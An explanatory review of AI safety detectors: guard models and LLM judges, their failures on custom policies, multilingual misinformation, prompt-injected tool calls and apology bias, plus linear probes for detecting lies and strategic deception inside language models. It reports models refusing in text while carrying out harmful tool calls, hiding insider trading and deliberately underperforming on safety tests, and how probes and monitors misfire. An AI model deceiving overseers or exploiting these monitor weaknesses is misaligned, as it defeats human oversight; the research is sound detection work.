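Some resistance to custom policies may be deliberate, since a guard that accepts any rule would be easy to misuse. But a newspaper may need to allow descriptions of violence that a general chatbot would block, and even if the newspaper writes its own policy, it may still get verdicts based on the policy of the company that trained the judge. Alloula's results are a good reason to test any guard with an adjustable policy, such as Shieldstral, on a policy that departs from the usual one. A guard that applies the policy it is given would then return different verdicts from one that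 is accurate only under the usual policy.

Wording can also affect a judge's verdicts when it shouldn't. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording one judge's instructions shifted the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points.

### Falsehood and the limits of the policy

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, tested how often three generations of Llama Guard flag requests for misinformation. They turned false claims that had circulated in eight regions in 2025 into 440 templates for requests to write an article. They then translated the templates into eight languages and filled in countries, politicians and other names from around the world. The resulting dataset, GlobalLies, provided 669,280 requests for the test. The table shows the share that each guard flagged as unsafe.

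| Language | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 0.7% | 10.2% | 50.3% |
| Arabic | 5.5% | 5.0% | 46.7% |
| English | 4.2% | 6.1% | 42.6% |
| Nepali | 0.2% | 4.0% | 42.2% |
| French | 1.5% | 8.3% | 37.8% |
| Turkish | 0.2% | 7.6% | 33.8% |
| Farsi | 0.2% | 4.7% | 31.9% |
| Igbo | 1.4% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

Khan and colleagues attribute the rise in the third generation mainly to its new defamation category. Llama Guard 3 also covers false information about electoral systems, but many false claims fit neither category. For example, one request was for an article claiming that the number of full-time jobs fell during the entire Biden administration. The claim could mislead readers about the economy, but it isn't about how elections work and doesn't clearly defame anyone.

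If Llama Guard 3 passes that request, it may be applying its policy correctly. For an operator who wants to stop misinformation, the fault is construct underrepresentation, which a more accurate guard with the same policy would share. The low rate in Igbo is a different kind of error. The requests make the same claims in every language and the policy doesn't change, so differences in harm don't explain the gap between Igbo and Urdu. Khan and colleagues suggest that the guard had too little training data in languages such as Igbo.

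Even the 50.3 per cent rate in Urdu doesn't show that the guard detects falsehood. Llama Guard does not look up claims, and these rates come only from requests based on false claims. A guard that flagged insulting stories about politicians or religious groups, whether true or false, could produce similar figures. Ruling this out would require comparing these rates with the guard's rates on matching requests based on true claims.

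Khan's team wrote 400 requests about true claims and used them to test another safeguard, which searched the web and let a request through only if the documents it found supported the claim. The safeguard reduced the writing of false articles by up to 53 per cent, but it also blocked many articles about true claims because the search often found no clear confirmation. It measured whether five search results confirmed a claim, which depends on how much people have published about the claim in the language of the search.

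Even harms that a policy names can be hard to judge. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that language models identified overt harms such as violence more reliably than problems with advice in regulated fields such as finance. Bad financial advice can look sound, so a judge needs to know the subject.

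### From words to actions

Many language models now work as agents that can send emails, run code or use other software tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models and found that every one sometimes refused a harmful request in its text while carrying it out through a tool. This happened 219 times even when the models' instructions stressed safety. A filter that checks only the text would have treated each of these responses as a proper refusal.

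Guards can read the tool calls too, but guards trained on conversations often misjudge them. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on three sets of agent records, with a safety label for each tool call. In one set, AgentHarm, the user openly asks for something harmful. The other two include prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads while doing an innocent task. The table shows the share of unsafe tool calls that each guard caught.

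| Guard | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 15% | 22% |
| Qwen3Guard | 85% | 8% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted without training | 96% | 60% | 100% |
| TS-Guard, trained on tool calls | 97% | 94% | 89% |

The first two guards seem to respond mainly to the user's request. That works when the request is harmful, but in the AgentDojo records the request is harmless and the danger comes from what the agent does next. Qwen3Guard's accuracy on those records was 70.6 per cent, slightly below the 71.1 per cent that a guard would get by never flagging anything.

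GPT-4o caught every unsafe call on AgentDojo, but its accuracy of 55.7 per cent implies that it also flagged about 62 per cent of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues observe that many guards raise a flag whenever the record contains an injected instruction, even if the agent ignores it. A guard that does this is detecting attempted attacks rather than unsafe actions.

Mou and colleagues' TS-Guard flagged about 7 per cent of the safe AgentDojo calls. Its 94 per cent on ASB is partly due to training on other parts of that dataset. Its training data included nothing from AgentHarm or AgentDojo, so the results on those two are better evidence that training on tool calls helps.

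*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 guards, including general models used as guards, on more than 1,000 records of tool use to find which ability makes a guard good at checking tool calls. The guards' scores correlated at 0.79 with benchmarks of handling structured data, the format in which agents call tools, and hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Jailbreak scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing a guard to check tool calls. A guard that can recognise harm may still score poorly on this task because it struggles with the format.

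Most of these guards look for forbidden actions. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can also do harm by failing to do something it should. For example, an agent might close a customer's account but fail to delete the personal data it was told to delete. Each tool call is harmless, so a guard that checks calls one by one has nothing to flag.

### Language models as safety judges

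Developers also use language models to grade how safe other models are, so a biased judge affects published comparisons and decisions about which model to release, as well as individual messages.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges, mostly models from 2024, by asking them which of two responses was safer. In one test the responses were identical except that one began with an apology, so the correct answer was a tie. Nine judges favoured the apologetic version, by net margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. One was almost indifferent, and one favoured the version without the apology.

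The effect was smaller in a more realistic test where the two responses came from different models, probably because the judges had real differences to consider. Adding an apology to all of one model's responses changed its share of wins by at most 15 points. The order of the two responses had a larger effect, up to 29 points for one judge. Either effect could reverse the ranking of two similar models.

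Checking the judges against human ratings would not have revealed their sensitivity to apologies, because judges that agreed more with people were not consistently less sensitive. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the example of a test set in which 80 per cent of the safe responses contain an apology, where a judge can agree with the human labels by recognising apologies. The test with identical responses separates the effect of the apology from that of the content by varying only the apology.

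They also tried panels that decide by majority vote. The best panel had three judges, chosen partly because some of their biases ran in opposite directions. It was more robust than most single judges but still reacted to apologies and to the order of the responses.

Later results are more encouraging. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added short framing texts to 600 responses without changing the responses, and the verdicts of most of their eight judges barely changed. The main exceptions were GPT-4o mini, a small general model, and Llama Guard 4. The most effective additions reversed 20 per cent of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts on harmful responses and 12 per cent of Llama Guard 4's. Another guard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, changed its verdicts no more often than when it judged the same response twice.

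Most of the effect came from additions that made a new claim. Changes to tone alone reversed about 2 per cent of the two susceptible judges' correct verdicts, far less than the losses sentiment caused in misinformation detectors. When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini a shorter set of grading rules with an instruction to ignore tone and framing, its worst result fell from 20 to 2 per cent.

### Hallucination detectors and the length of an answer

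Hallucination detectors flag answers that a language model has made up. Researchers often test them on questions with known answers, and many have used word overlap with a reference answer to decide automatically whether the model was right.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer is "Paris". "Paris" gets a perfect F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference. "The capital of France is Paris" is just as correct, but only one of its six words is in the reference. Its precision is 1/6 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.29. A test that counts every answer scoring below 0.3 as a hallucination would mark the longer answer wrong. A detector that only flags long answers would then appear to work.

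Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, found that this kind of scoring had inflated published results. When they used a language model's verdicts instead, which matched human judgement better, some established detectors' measured performance fell by up to 46 per cent. They also found that using answer length as a detector could work about as well as elaborate methods.

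Answer length may be somewhat informative if models ramble when they don't know the answer. It would still be a poor way to detect short, confident fabrications such as a wrong date or a false name. Builders of a new detector should therefore at least show that it outperforms answer length on labels that don't depend on word overlap.

### The case for imperfect filters

Guard models have explicit policies, which make gaps in coverage easier to find and fix. Anyone can read Llama Guard's categories and see that they do not cover misinformation in general, whereas a toxicity score does not show what it leaves out. The new defamation category partly fills the misinformation gap.

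They can also point to Arbiter and the smaller Polish guard as examples of progress on false alarms. The fix for refusal language and TS-Guard's results suggest that builders can correct many faults once someone has measured them.

The consequences of a mistake also depend on what happens after a flag. Mou's team compared two ways of using TS-Guard with an agent built on GPT-4o. Without a guard, prompt injection attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 56 per cent of the time, and the agent completed 27 per cent of its legitimate tasks. Stopping the agent at each flag cut the attack success rate to 1 per cent but also lowered task completion to 21 per cent. Giving the agent the guard's explanation and letting it continue stopped nearly as many attacks and raised task completion to 43 per cent.

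A filter is usually one layer of protection among several, so it need not catch everything. If two layers each miss 20 per cent of harmful requests and their misses are independent, 4 per cent get past both. But if both rely on the same proxy, they may miss the same requests, in which case the second layer adds no protection.

A safety layer, such as the model's own refusals, can also be nearly useless in one language. In Khan's study, Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote the requested article for more than 97 per cent of the false claims in Nepali, whichever region they concerned. Llama Guard 3 flagged 42 per cent of the Nepali requests, so the two layers together would still let through most of the false articles.

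## Probes that look for lies inside a language model

Guard models read only text, where a lie can look exactly like an honest mistake. Probes read a language model's internal activations. If those activations represent the truth while the model writes something false, a probe could detect the mismatch. But probes, like other detectors, learn from labelled examples, so they can also learn to detect features that happen to accompany lying in those examples.

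### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.3 70B, which many probe studies use, has 80 layers, and each list contains 8,192 numbers.

A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, write its score as

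g(h) = h · θ + β

where h is the list of activations, θ the list of weights and β the constant. Many probes then convert the score to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)). Suppose a tiny model had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, with a constant of −0.1. The score would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.0, and p would be 0.73.

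To find the weights, researchers run the model on labelled examples and record its activations. They then usually fit a logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until p is high for examples with one label and low for the rest. A quicker method subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the difference as the weights. Researchers also have to choose which layer and tokens to take the activations from.

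Probes need little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway. Their scores are easy to overinterpret, though. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain, or only that the probe can't separate true statements from false ones.

### Labels from facts and labels from instructions

Researchers train truth probes on simple statements labeled true or false, such as "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Peru". The labels reflect what people know, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that this is a flawed proxy for what the model knows. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but if the model never encountered Bissau in training, it has no knowledge for a probe to find. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested statements about invented places, which an ordinary probe has to classify as either true or false. Across 16 language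 models, they found a third signal for such statements, distinct from the signals for true and false.

Other probes are trained using instructions to be honest or deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used method from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). Researchers tell the model to pretend to be an honest person and insert a fact as its answer, then insert the same fact after telling the model to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe is trained to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. It isn't given the last five tokens of the fact, so the text it gets might be "The blue whale is the" without the word that makes the sentence true or false. Because the fact is worded identically in both versions, the instruction serves as a proxy label for the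 intent to deceive.

How good a proxy it is depends on how reliably the model obeys. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often the label "told to deceive" agrees with "lied" when the two instructions are equally common:

½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. If it lies 5 per cent of the time when told to be honest and 80 per cent when told to deceive, the two labels agree in 87.5 per cent of cases. In one of Jayabahu's controls, probes could distinguish the two instructions even when the inserted responses contained no answer and so could not differ in whether they were lies.

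### Falsehood, belief, lying and intent

Four things are easy to confuse here: a statement being false, the model representing it as false, the model lying, and the model intending to deceive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a definition of lying as stating something one believes to be false. Gupta and colleagues, whose review of research on humanlike misbehaviour in AI covers many probe studies, describe strategic deception as a planned effort to cause false beliefs in pursuit of some other goal.

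Suppose a model is answering a buyer's questions about a used car with faulty brakes:

| What the model does | Statement is false | Model represents it as false | Model lies | Model intends to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes that the brakes are fine because its records are wrong | Yes | No | No | No |
| Writes it as a line in a play that the buyer requested | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Writes it to make the sale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
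| Praises the engine to distract the buyer from the brakes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Writes that the brakes are fine to make the sale, unaware that a mechanic has just repaired them | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A mismatch between a probe and the model's answer doesn't prove that the model is lying either. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) describe a model that answered "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a probe on the same model favoured "no". They compared probes with direct answers from two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The probes were more accurate on all three, with the largest gap being 71 per cent to 50 per cent. But in most disagreements, either the probe or the model was unsure. Cases where the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right were common on only one set. Even these may not be lies,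 because a model can answer without using the information the probe reads.

### Negation and prominent features

Levinstein and Herrmann raised early doubts about truth probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They rebuilt two kinds of probe and found that neither worked reliably on negated statements, even with negations in the training data, according to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024). A truth probe should label "Lyon is in France" true and "Lyon is not in France" false, but a probe that had only learned which cities and countries belong together would label both true.

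Levinstein and Herrmann also objected on conceptual grounds that many properties correlate with truth in a model's training text, such as how many people believe a claim, and a probe could detect any of them instead.

Later researchers partly solved the negation problem. As Jayabahu recounts, Bürger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes truth with a signal that depends on whether the statement is negated. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two.

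Some researchers tried to train probes without labels. Their best-known method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe so that its outputs for a statement and its negation add up to 1, and penalises it for giving both 0.5. They hoped that only the model's knowledge would meet these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features meet them too.

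For example, a probe could give 1 to the statement and 0 to its negation whenever the text mentions a city, and the reverse otherwise. Its outputs would always add up to 1 and never be uncertain, but they would only track whether the text mentions a city. Farquhar and colleagues found in experiments that such methods picked out whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. They expect future unsupervised methods to have trouble separating the model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

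Context can also make a probe's scores less reliable. A probe should score "The children are wet" higher when it follows "Four children are playing in some water", which supports it. Schouten and colleagues found that their probes generally responded to relevant sentences, but that irrelevant context often changed the scores too.

### Honest answers that look deceptive

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied strategic deception rather than false statements, testing their probes on scenarios in which a model had a reason to deceive, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. Jayabahu reports their AUROCs as between 0.96 and 0.999. These scores are high for a probe trained on simple facts, and they suggest that instructed and strategic deception have something in common inside the model.

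But Natarajan and colleagues note that the probe also fired on some completely honest responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes may detect topics related to deception instead of deception itself.

Gupta and colleagues tested this concern on two of these probes for Llama 3.3 70B. One was trained on pairs of instructions, and the other on role-played scenes in which a character had a reason to lie. In the new tests, the model openly followed requests and wasn't trying to fool the user, so every response counted as honest and every flag was a false positive.

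| Type of response | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 87 to 100% |
| A game of "Wrong Answers Only" | 87 to 100% |
| Counterfactual statements | 87 to 100% |
| An actor reciting a character's lie | 87 to 100% |
| A medieval peasant's beliefs | 4% for the instruction probe, 96% for the role-play probe |
| An alien visitor's observations | Below 36% |
| A paraphrase or translation of a character's lie | Below 36% |

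Whether all of these flags are mistakes depends on what the probe is meant to detect. An answer in a "Wrong Answers Only" game is false, and the model probably represents it as false, so flagging it would be correct for a probe meant to detect represented falsehood but a mistake for one meant to detect deceptive intent. The results are therefore evidence against treating these scores as a measure of deceptive intent.

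The probes flagged most of the actor's recitals but far fewer paraphrases, even though both can repeat the same sort of lie. False content alone doesn't explain that difference, so speaking as the character seems to matter too.

The low rate for the alien offers limited reassurance. In the example that Gupta and colleagues print, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. If many of its other answers are also correct, the low rate mostly shows that the probes rarely flag true statements written in an odd style.

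These tests contain no lies, so they can't measure how many lies the probes would catch. Gupta and colleagues also caution that other probes and models may behave differently.

Researchers have suggested that negative sentiment, like high-stakes vocabulary and villainous characters, could trigger a deception probe. This is a reasonable suspicion because misinformation detectors readily learn tone. Training a probe on paired honest and deceptive instructions could encourage the same problem, since "deceptive" is a more negative word than "honest" and appears in only one instruction of each pair.

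However, neither the stress tests nor the experiments by von Klinski's and Natarajan's teams vary sentiment while holding honesty fixed, so we don't yet know whether these probes track negative sentiment. The existing results show only that a false alarm doesn't require a negative tone. The probes flagged nearly all responses in the "Wrong Answers Only" game, where one response describes the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for flamenco-dancing vines.

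### Falsehoods told in character

Von Klinski and colleagues studied whether probes catch false statements that a model makes in character. They wrote prompts for 15 characters with false beliefs. Five are from the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer, five are fictional, such as a British wizard from the world of Harry Potter, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician.

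Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions in short sentences, once as a helpful assistant and once as the character, which gave 8,916 responses. The researchers kept only questions that all the models answered correctly as the assistant and falsely in character, and the first author checked the final set by hand.

All the responses under "You are a staunch flat-earther" are false and all those under the assistant's prompt are true, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which they placed both the true and false answers after the character's prompt, so that only the answers differed.

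They also built three smaller tests that set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, with many rounds of wrong answers already filled in. A false answer to the next question is then more likely than a true one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character called Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. It leaves the model free to agree or disagree with Nora.
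- **Instruction compliance.** The model has to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule, and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

The team tested a new probe and eight earlier ones, including one in two versions. The table gives their AUROCs on Llama. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
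|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, without chat formatting | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-played scenes (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
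| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three small tests. All but one scored below chance on the compliance test, and the exception ranked answers backwards on two other tests. The researchers suggest that probes confuse falsehood with rule-breaking because training teaches models to be honest, so a false answer usually also breaks a rule.

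A probe that responds to truth can still score near 0 on the compliance test. The test always sets truth against rule-following, so a probe that responds to both will score badly if it gives more weight to the rule. The chat-trained truth probe scored 0.105 on compliance but a perfect 1.000 on likelihood, and it could hardly have scored that well on likelihood without responding to truth.

The small tests also explain only part of why probes fail under the characters' prompts. The probe trained on true and false answers to the same prompt did worst on compliance, yet it did well when both answers followed the character's prompt. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three small tests with scores of at least 0.990 but scored 0.171 under the characters' prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounding features probably remain to be found.

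### What made the new probe better

The new probe's training data is similar to that of the chat-trained truth probe. The main addition is a set of questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. In one example, the instruction is to always answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both "Yes" and "No" as answers and label "Yes" as honest, even though it violates the instruction and the model is much less likely to give it.

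To check whether this addition made the difference, they trained a version that used the same topics as the older probe. It scored 0.975 under the characters' prompts, compared with 0.885 for the older probe, and 1.000 on compliance, compared with 0.105.

The perfect scores on the small tests are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers designed the training data to remove those confounds. The results with characters are better evidence, because the probe never trained on characters. There the new probe averaged at least 0.900 on each of the three models, which no earlier probe did. On Gemma 3, however, the probe trained on answers to the same prompt did better under the characters' prompts, scoring 0.934 to the new probe's 0.900.

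The new probe also has a weakness with fictional characters that the averages don't show. When both answers followed the British wizard's prompt, it scored 0.892 on Llama and only 0.693 on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn from so much text about fictional worlds that facts about those worlds become entangled with facts about the real one.

### Two targets that always coincide

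The compliance problem has an extreme form that Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse when reporting to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same.

In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a researcher who trains a probe only on these conversations will use the same labels and get the same probe whichever of the two it is meant to predict. Testing on more conversations from the same distribution can't show which target the probe was trained to predict, because its accuracy and AUROC would be the same for both.

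Conversations with rivals can show whether a probe tracks the truth or the prescribed answer, because the two are opposites there. The probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer is therefore 1 minus its AUROC for the truth. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by rewarding it for playing the game well, until it answered falsely in every test conversation with a rival. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, and so 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The first figure alone could look as if the model had learned to hide the truth.

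A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit. The first probe's below-chance score is what one would expect if it followed the prescribed answer.

A second experiment shows that ordinary validation can miss large differences between probes. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B different instructions to deceive rivals and trained one probe on conversations with allies under a reference instruction and another on conversations with allies under a new one. Both probes correctly classified every held-out ally conversation under the new instruction. On the same rival conversations, one probe scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

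Aliasing doesn't always lead a probe to the wrong target. Two other models gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and the ally-trained probes on those models still ranked the truth well, at 0.815 and 0.969. When the labels fit more than one target, other features of the training determine which one the probe learns.

The game is a limited model of real deception because the prompt states the secret bit, so the better probe may simply detect a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both groups did no better than chance until about halfway through Gemma 2's layers, then reached 1.000. This result makes simple copying less likely, although the model deceived less consistently in that version.

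Training on both groups also gave the probe about twice as many examples, so the different labels may not explain all of the improvement. The training requires labelled examples of deception, which a company may not have for a model it has not yet caught lying.

Few real datasets have perfect aliasing, but many come close. In a dataset of ordinary helpful conversations, very few true answers violate an instruction, so truth and compliance nearly coincide. The forced wrong answers in von Klinski's training data separate the two, much as the rivals do in the game.

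### One general probe or several targeted ones

A company that wants to monitor a model for deception could look for one probe that catches every kind or use several that each catch one kind. Natarajan and colleagues compared these options on Gemma 2 9B. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and telling part of the truth, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

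| Choice of probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| The single probe that did best on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| The best targeted probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The gain was largest on a dataset where models are pressured to contradict facts they have learned. The standard probe scored 0.374 and the best targeted one 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about faulty software in its 737 MAX aircraft. The standard probe flags the model's truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions about overt lies does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe flags truth-telling as suspicious when the role calls for a lie, which resembles the compliance problem.

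The 0.797 is too high because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results on that same dataset. When they chose on one half of a dataset and tested on the other, the chosen probe came first again 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance, so part of the advantage is real. On invented scenarios where they knew the type of deception in advance, the probe for that type beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight.

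Probes trained directly on examples from each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. However, each probe's training and test examples came from the same source, so it could have relied on anything that separated honest from deceptive responses in that dataset.

Natarajan and colleagues interpret their probes as detecting intent because the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance and the choice of facts only 2.5 per cent. This is weak evidence for intent because the instruction is the label, so changing it changes what the probe learns to predict, whether that is an intention or just the effect of reading certain words. In Jayabahu's control, probes separated the instructions even though there were no lies to detect, so the second explanation is possible.

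Targeted probes may also fail when the model deceives without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested this on Llama 3.1 70B, using scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive. A probe trained on instructed deception separated honest from deceptive responses fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.918. A probe trained on spontaneous deception did better, with 0.981, and also reached 0.999 on instructed deception.

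Telling types of deception apart was much harder. Probes trained on instructed examples correctly identified only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of omissions, although they recognised 99.5 per cent of honest responses. A company that trained a fabrication probe on instructed lies could therefore miss most of the fabrications it wanted to catch. The study covers one model, and another language model labelled the spontaneous responses, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Polygraphs have a similar problem, because the evidence for them comes mostly from mock crimes.

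Running several probes also increases false alarms. If 16 probes each flagged 1 per cent of honest responses and their errors were independent, about 15 per cent of honest responses would get at least one flag. The true figure would be lower, because many of Natarajan's probes gave similar scores. Targeted probes make most sense for a company that knows which kind of deception it is looking for, such as a model hiding its abilities during safety tests, and has realistic examples to check the probes on. A company that doesn't know which kind to expect still needs a general probe, even if it is mediocre.

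### What a role-playing model believes

All of these tests assume that researchers can say what the model believes. When a model plays a flat-earther and writes that the Earth is flat, it isn't obvious whose belief counts. One could argue that the model is lying because it "knows" better, that the character believes the claim, or that a system able to play both a conspiracy theorist and a climate scientist has no beliefs of its own.

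Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as any statement that contradicts the model's default belief, even one made in character. They take the default belief to be the answer the helpful assistant gives consistently. They chose this definition because a false statement can harm a user whatever caused it. The definition makes the experiments clear, but it is closer to "a statement the model represents as false" than to the everyday meaning of a lie. For example, a perfect probe of this kind would flag every false line in a villain's dialogue that a novelist had requested.

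Evidence from model activations gives the definition some support. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They used truth probes to score claims that the figures would have believed but that are now known to be false, on a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Prompting changed what the models wrote but had little effect on these scores. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers raised the scores by only 0.05.

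Deeper training had more effect. A method that also trains the model to describe itself as the character raised the scores by 0.12. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. This raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, that model defended false claims 56 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for models with only the lighter training in character. The assistant's answers may therefore be a reasonable standard for a model following a role-play prompt, but a poor one for a model whose training has changed what it represents as true.

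This argument is partly circular, because Sturgeon and colleagues use a truth probe to find out what the model believes. They acknowledge that the probe may track a related property, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. A similar probe in von Klinski's tests, trained on simple statements without chat formatting, scored only 0.607 on Llama when both answers followed the character's prompt. The behavioural results support the same conclusion without relying on a probe, but a model can defend a claim it doesn't believe because it is still playing the character.

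## Checking and correcting a detector that relies on a proxy

Fact-checkers can't read every post, and nobody can look up what a language model believes, so detectors will keep relying on proxies. Developers can still measure how far a proxy departs from its target and correct some of the resulting errors.

### Write down the target and its boundary cases

A definition is most useful for settling doubtful cases. With only the instruction "flag false answers", a labeller can't know how to treat satire, a prediction, a villain's lie in a story the user requested, or a true statement that omits something important. Builders should write down a decision on each, with an example. In their survey of misinformation datasets, Verhoeven and colleagues found that satire and propaganda were especially divisive, because some definitions explicitly include them and others exclude them. Two detectors trained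 on such datasets can label the same satirical article differently and both be right by their own definitions.

Some items need a third label, like the "neither" that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave to statements about invented places. Fact-checkers need a similar option for claims they can't verify, because otherwise they have to guess and may rely on tone.

The definition also has to fit the claim the builders want to make. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) asks evaluators to state that claim first and decide whether it concerns a criterion or a construct. "The monitor catches 80 per cent of the answers our fact-checkers would reject" concerns a criterion, so the builders can test it by comparing the monitor's results directly with the fact-checkers' judgments. A claim such as "The monitor keeps our chatbot honest" needs much more evidence because it concerns a construct.

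Builders can define a target well and still have chosen the wrong one. A detector with a flawless definition of falsehood would not flag the *Chicago Tribune*'s vaccine headline, because the headline wasn't false.

### Label a random sample directly

A direct label comes from someone who checks the target itself, for instance by researching whether a claim is true, without seeing the detector's score. The labelled items should be a random sample of everything the detector will process, including items it doesn't flag.

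*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) shows how much the choice of sample matters. Researchers labelled posts from the social network Bluesky and judged that 83.7 per cent of those it had moderated were unsafe, compared with 2.7 per cent of random posts. Bluesky's flags are therefore usually right, but finding the unsafe posts it misses requires checking posts it did not moderate. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 27 per cent of the 445 language-model benchmarks in Bean's review relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever items were easy to get rather than choosing them at random.

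A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the harm rate, but it contains few examples of a rare harm. At a rate of 2.7 per cent, a sample of 1,000 posts would include about 27 unsafe ones. If a detector catches roughly half of those, the margin of error on its recall is about 19 percentage points. Even if labellers find no harm in 1,000 outputs, the true rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent.

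### Score a baseline that sees only the proxy

Suppose a company monitors its chatbot's answers for false claims. Fact-checkers label 1,000 random answers and find that 120 are false. The monitor classifies 900 of the 1,000 correctly, an accuracy of 90 per cent. It flags 80 of the false answers and wrongly flags 60 others.

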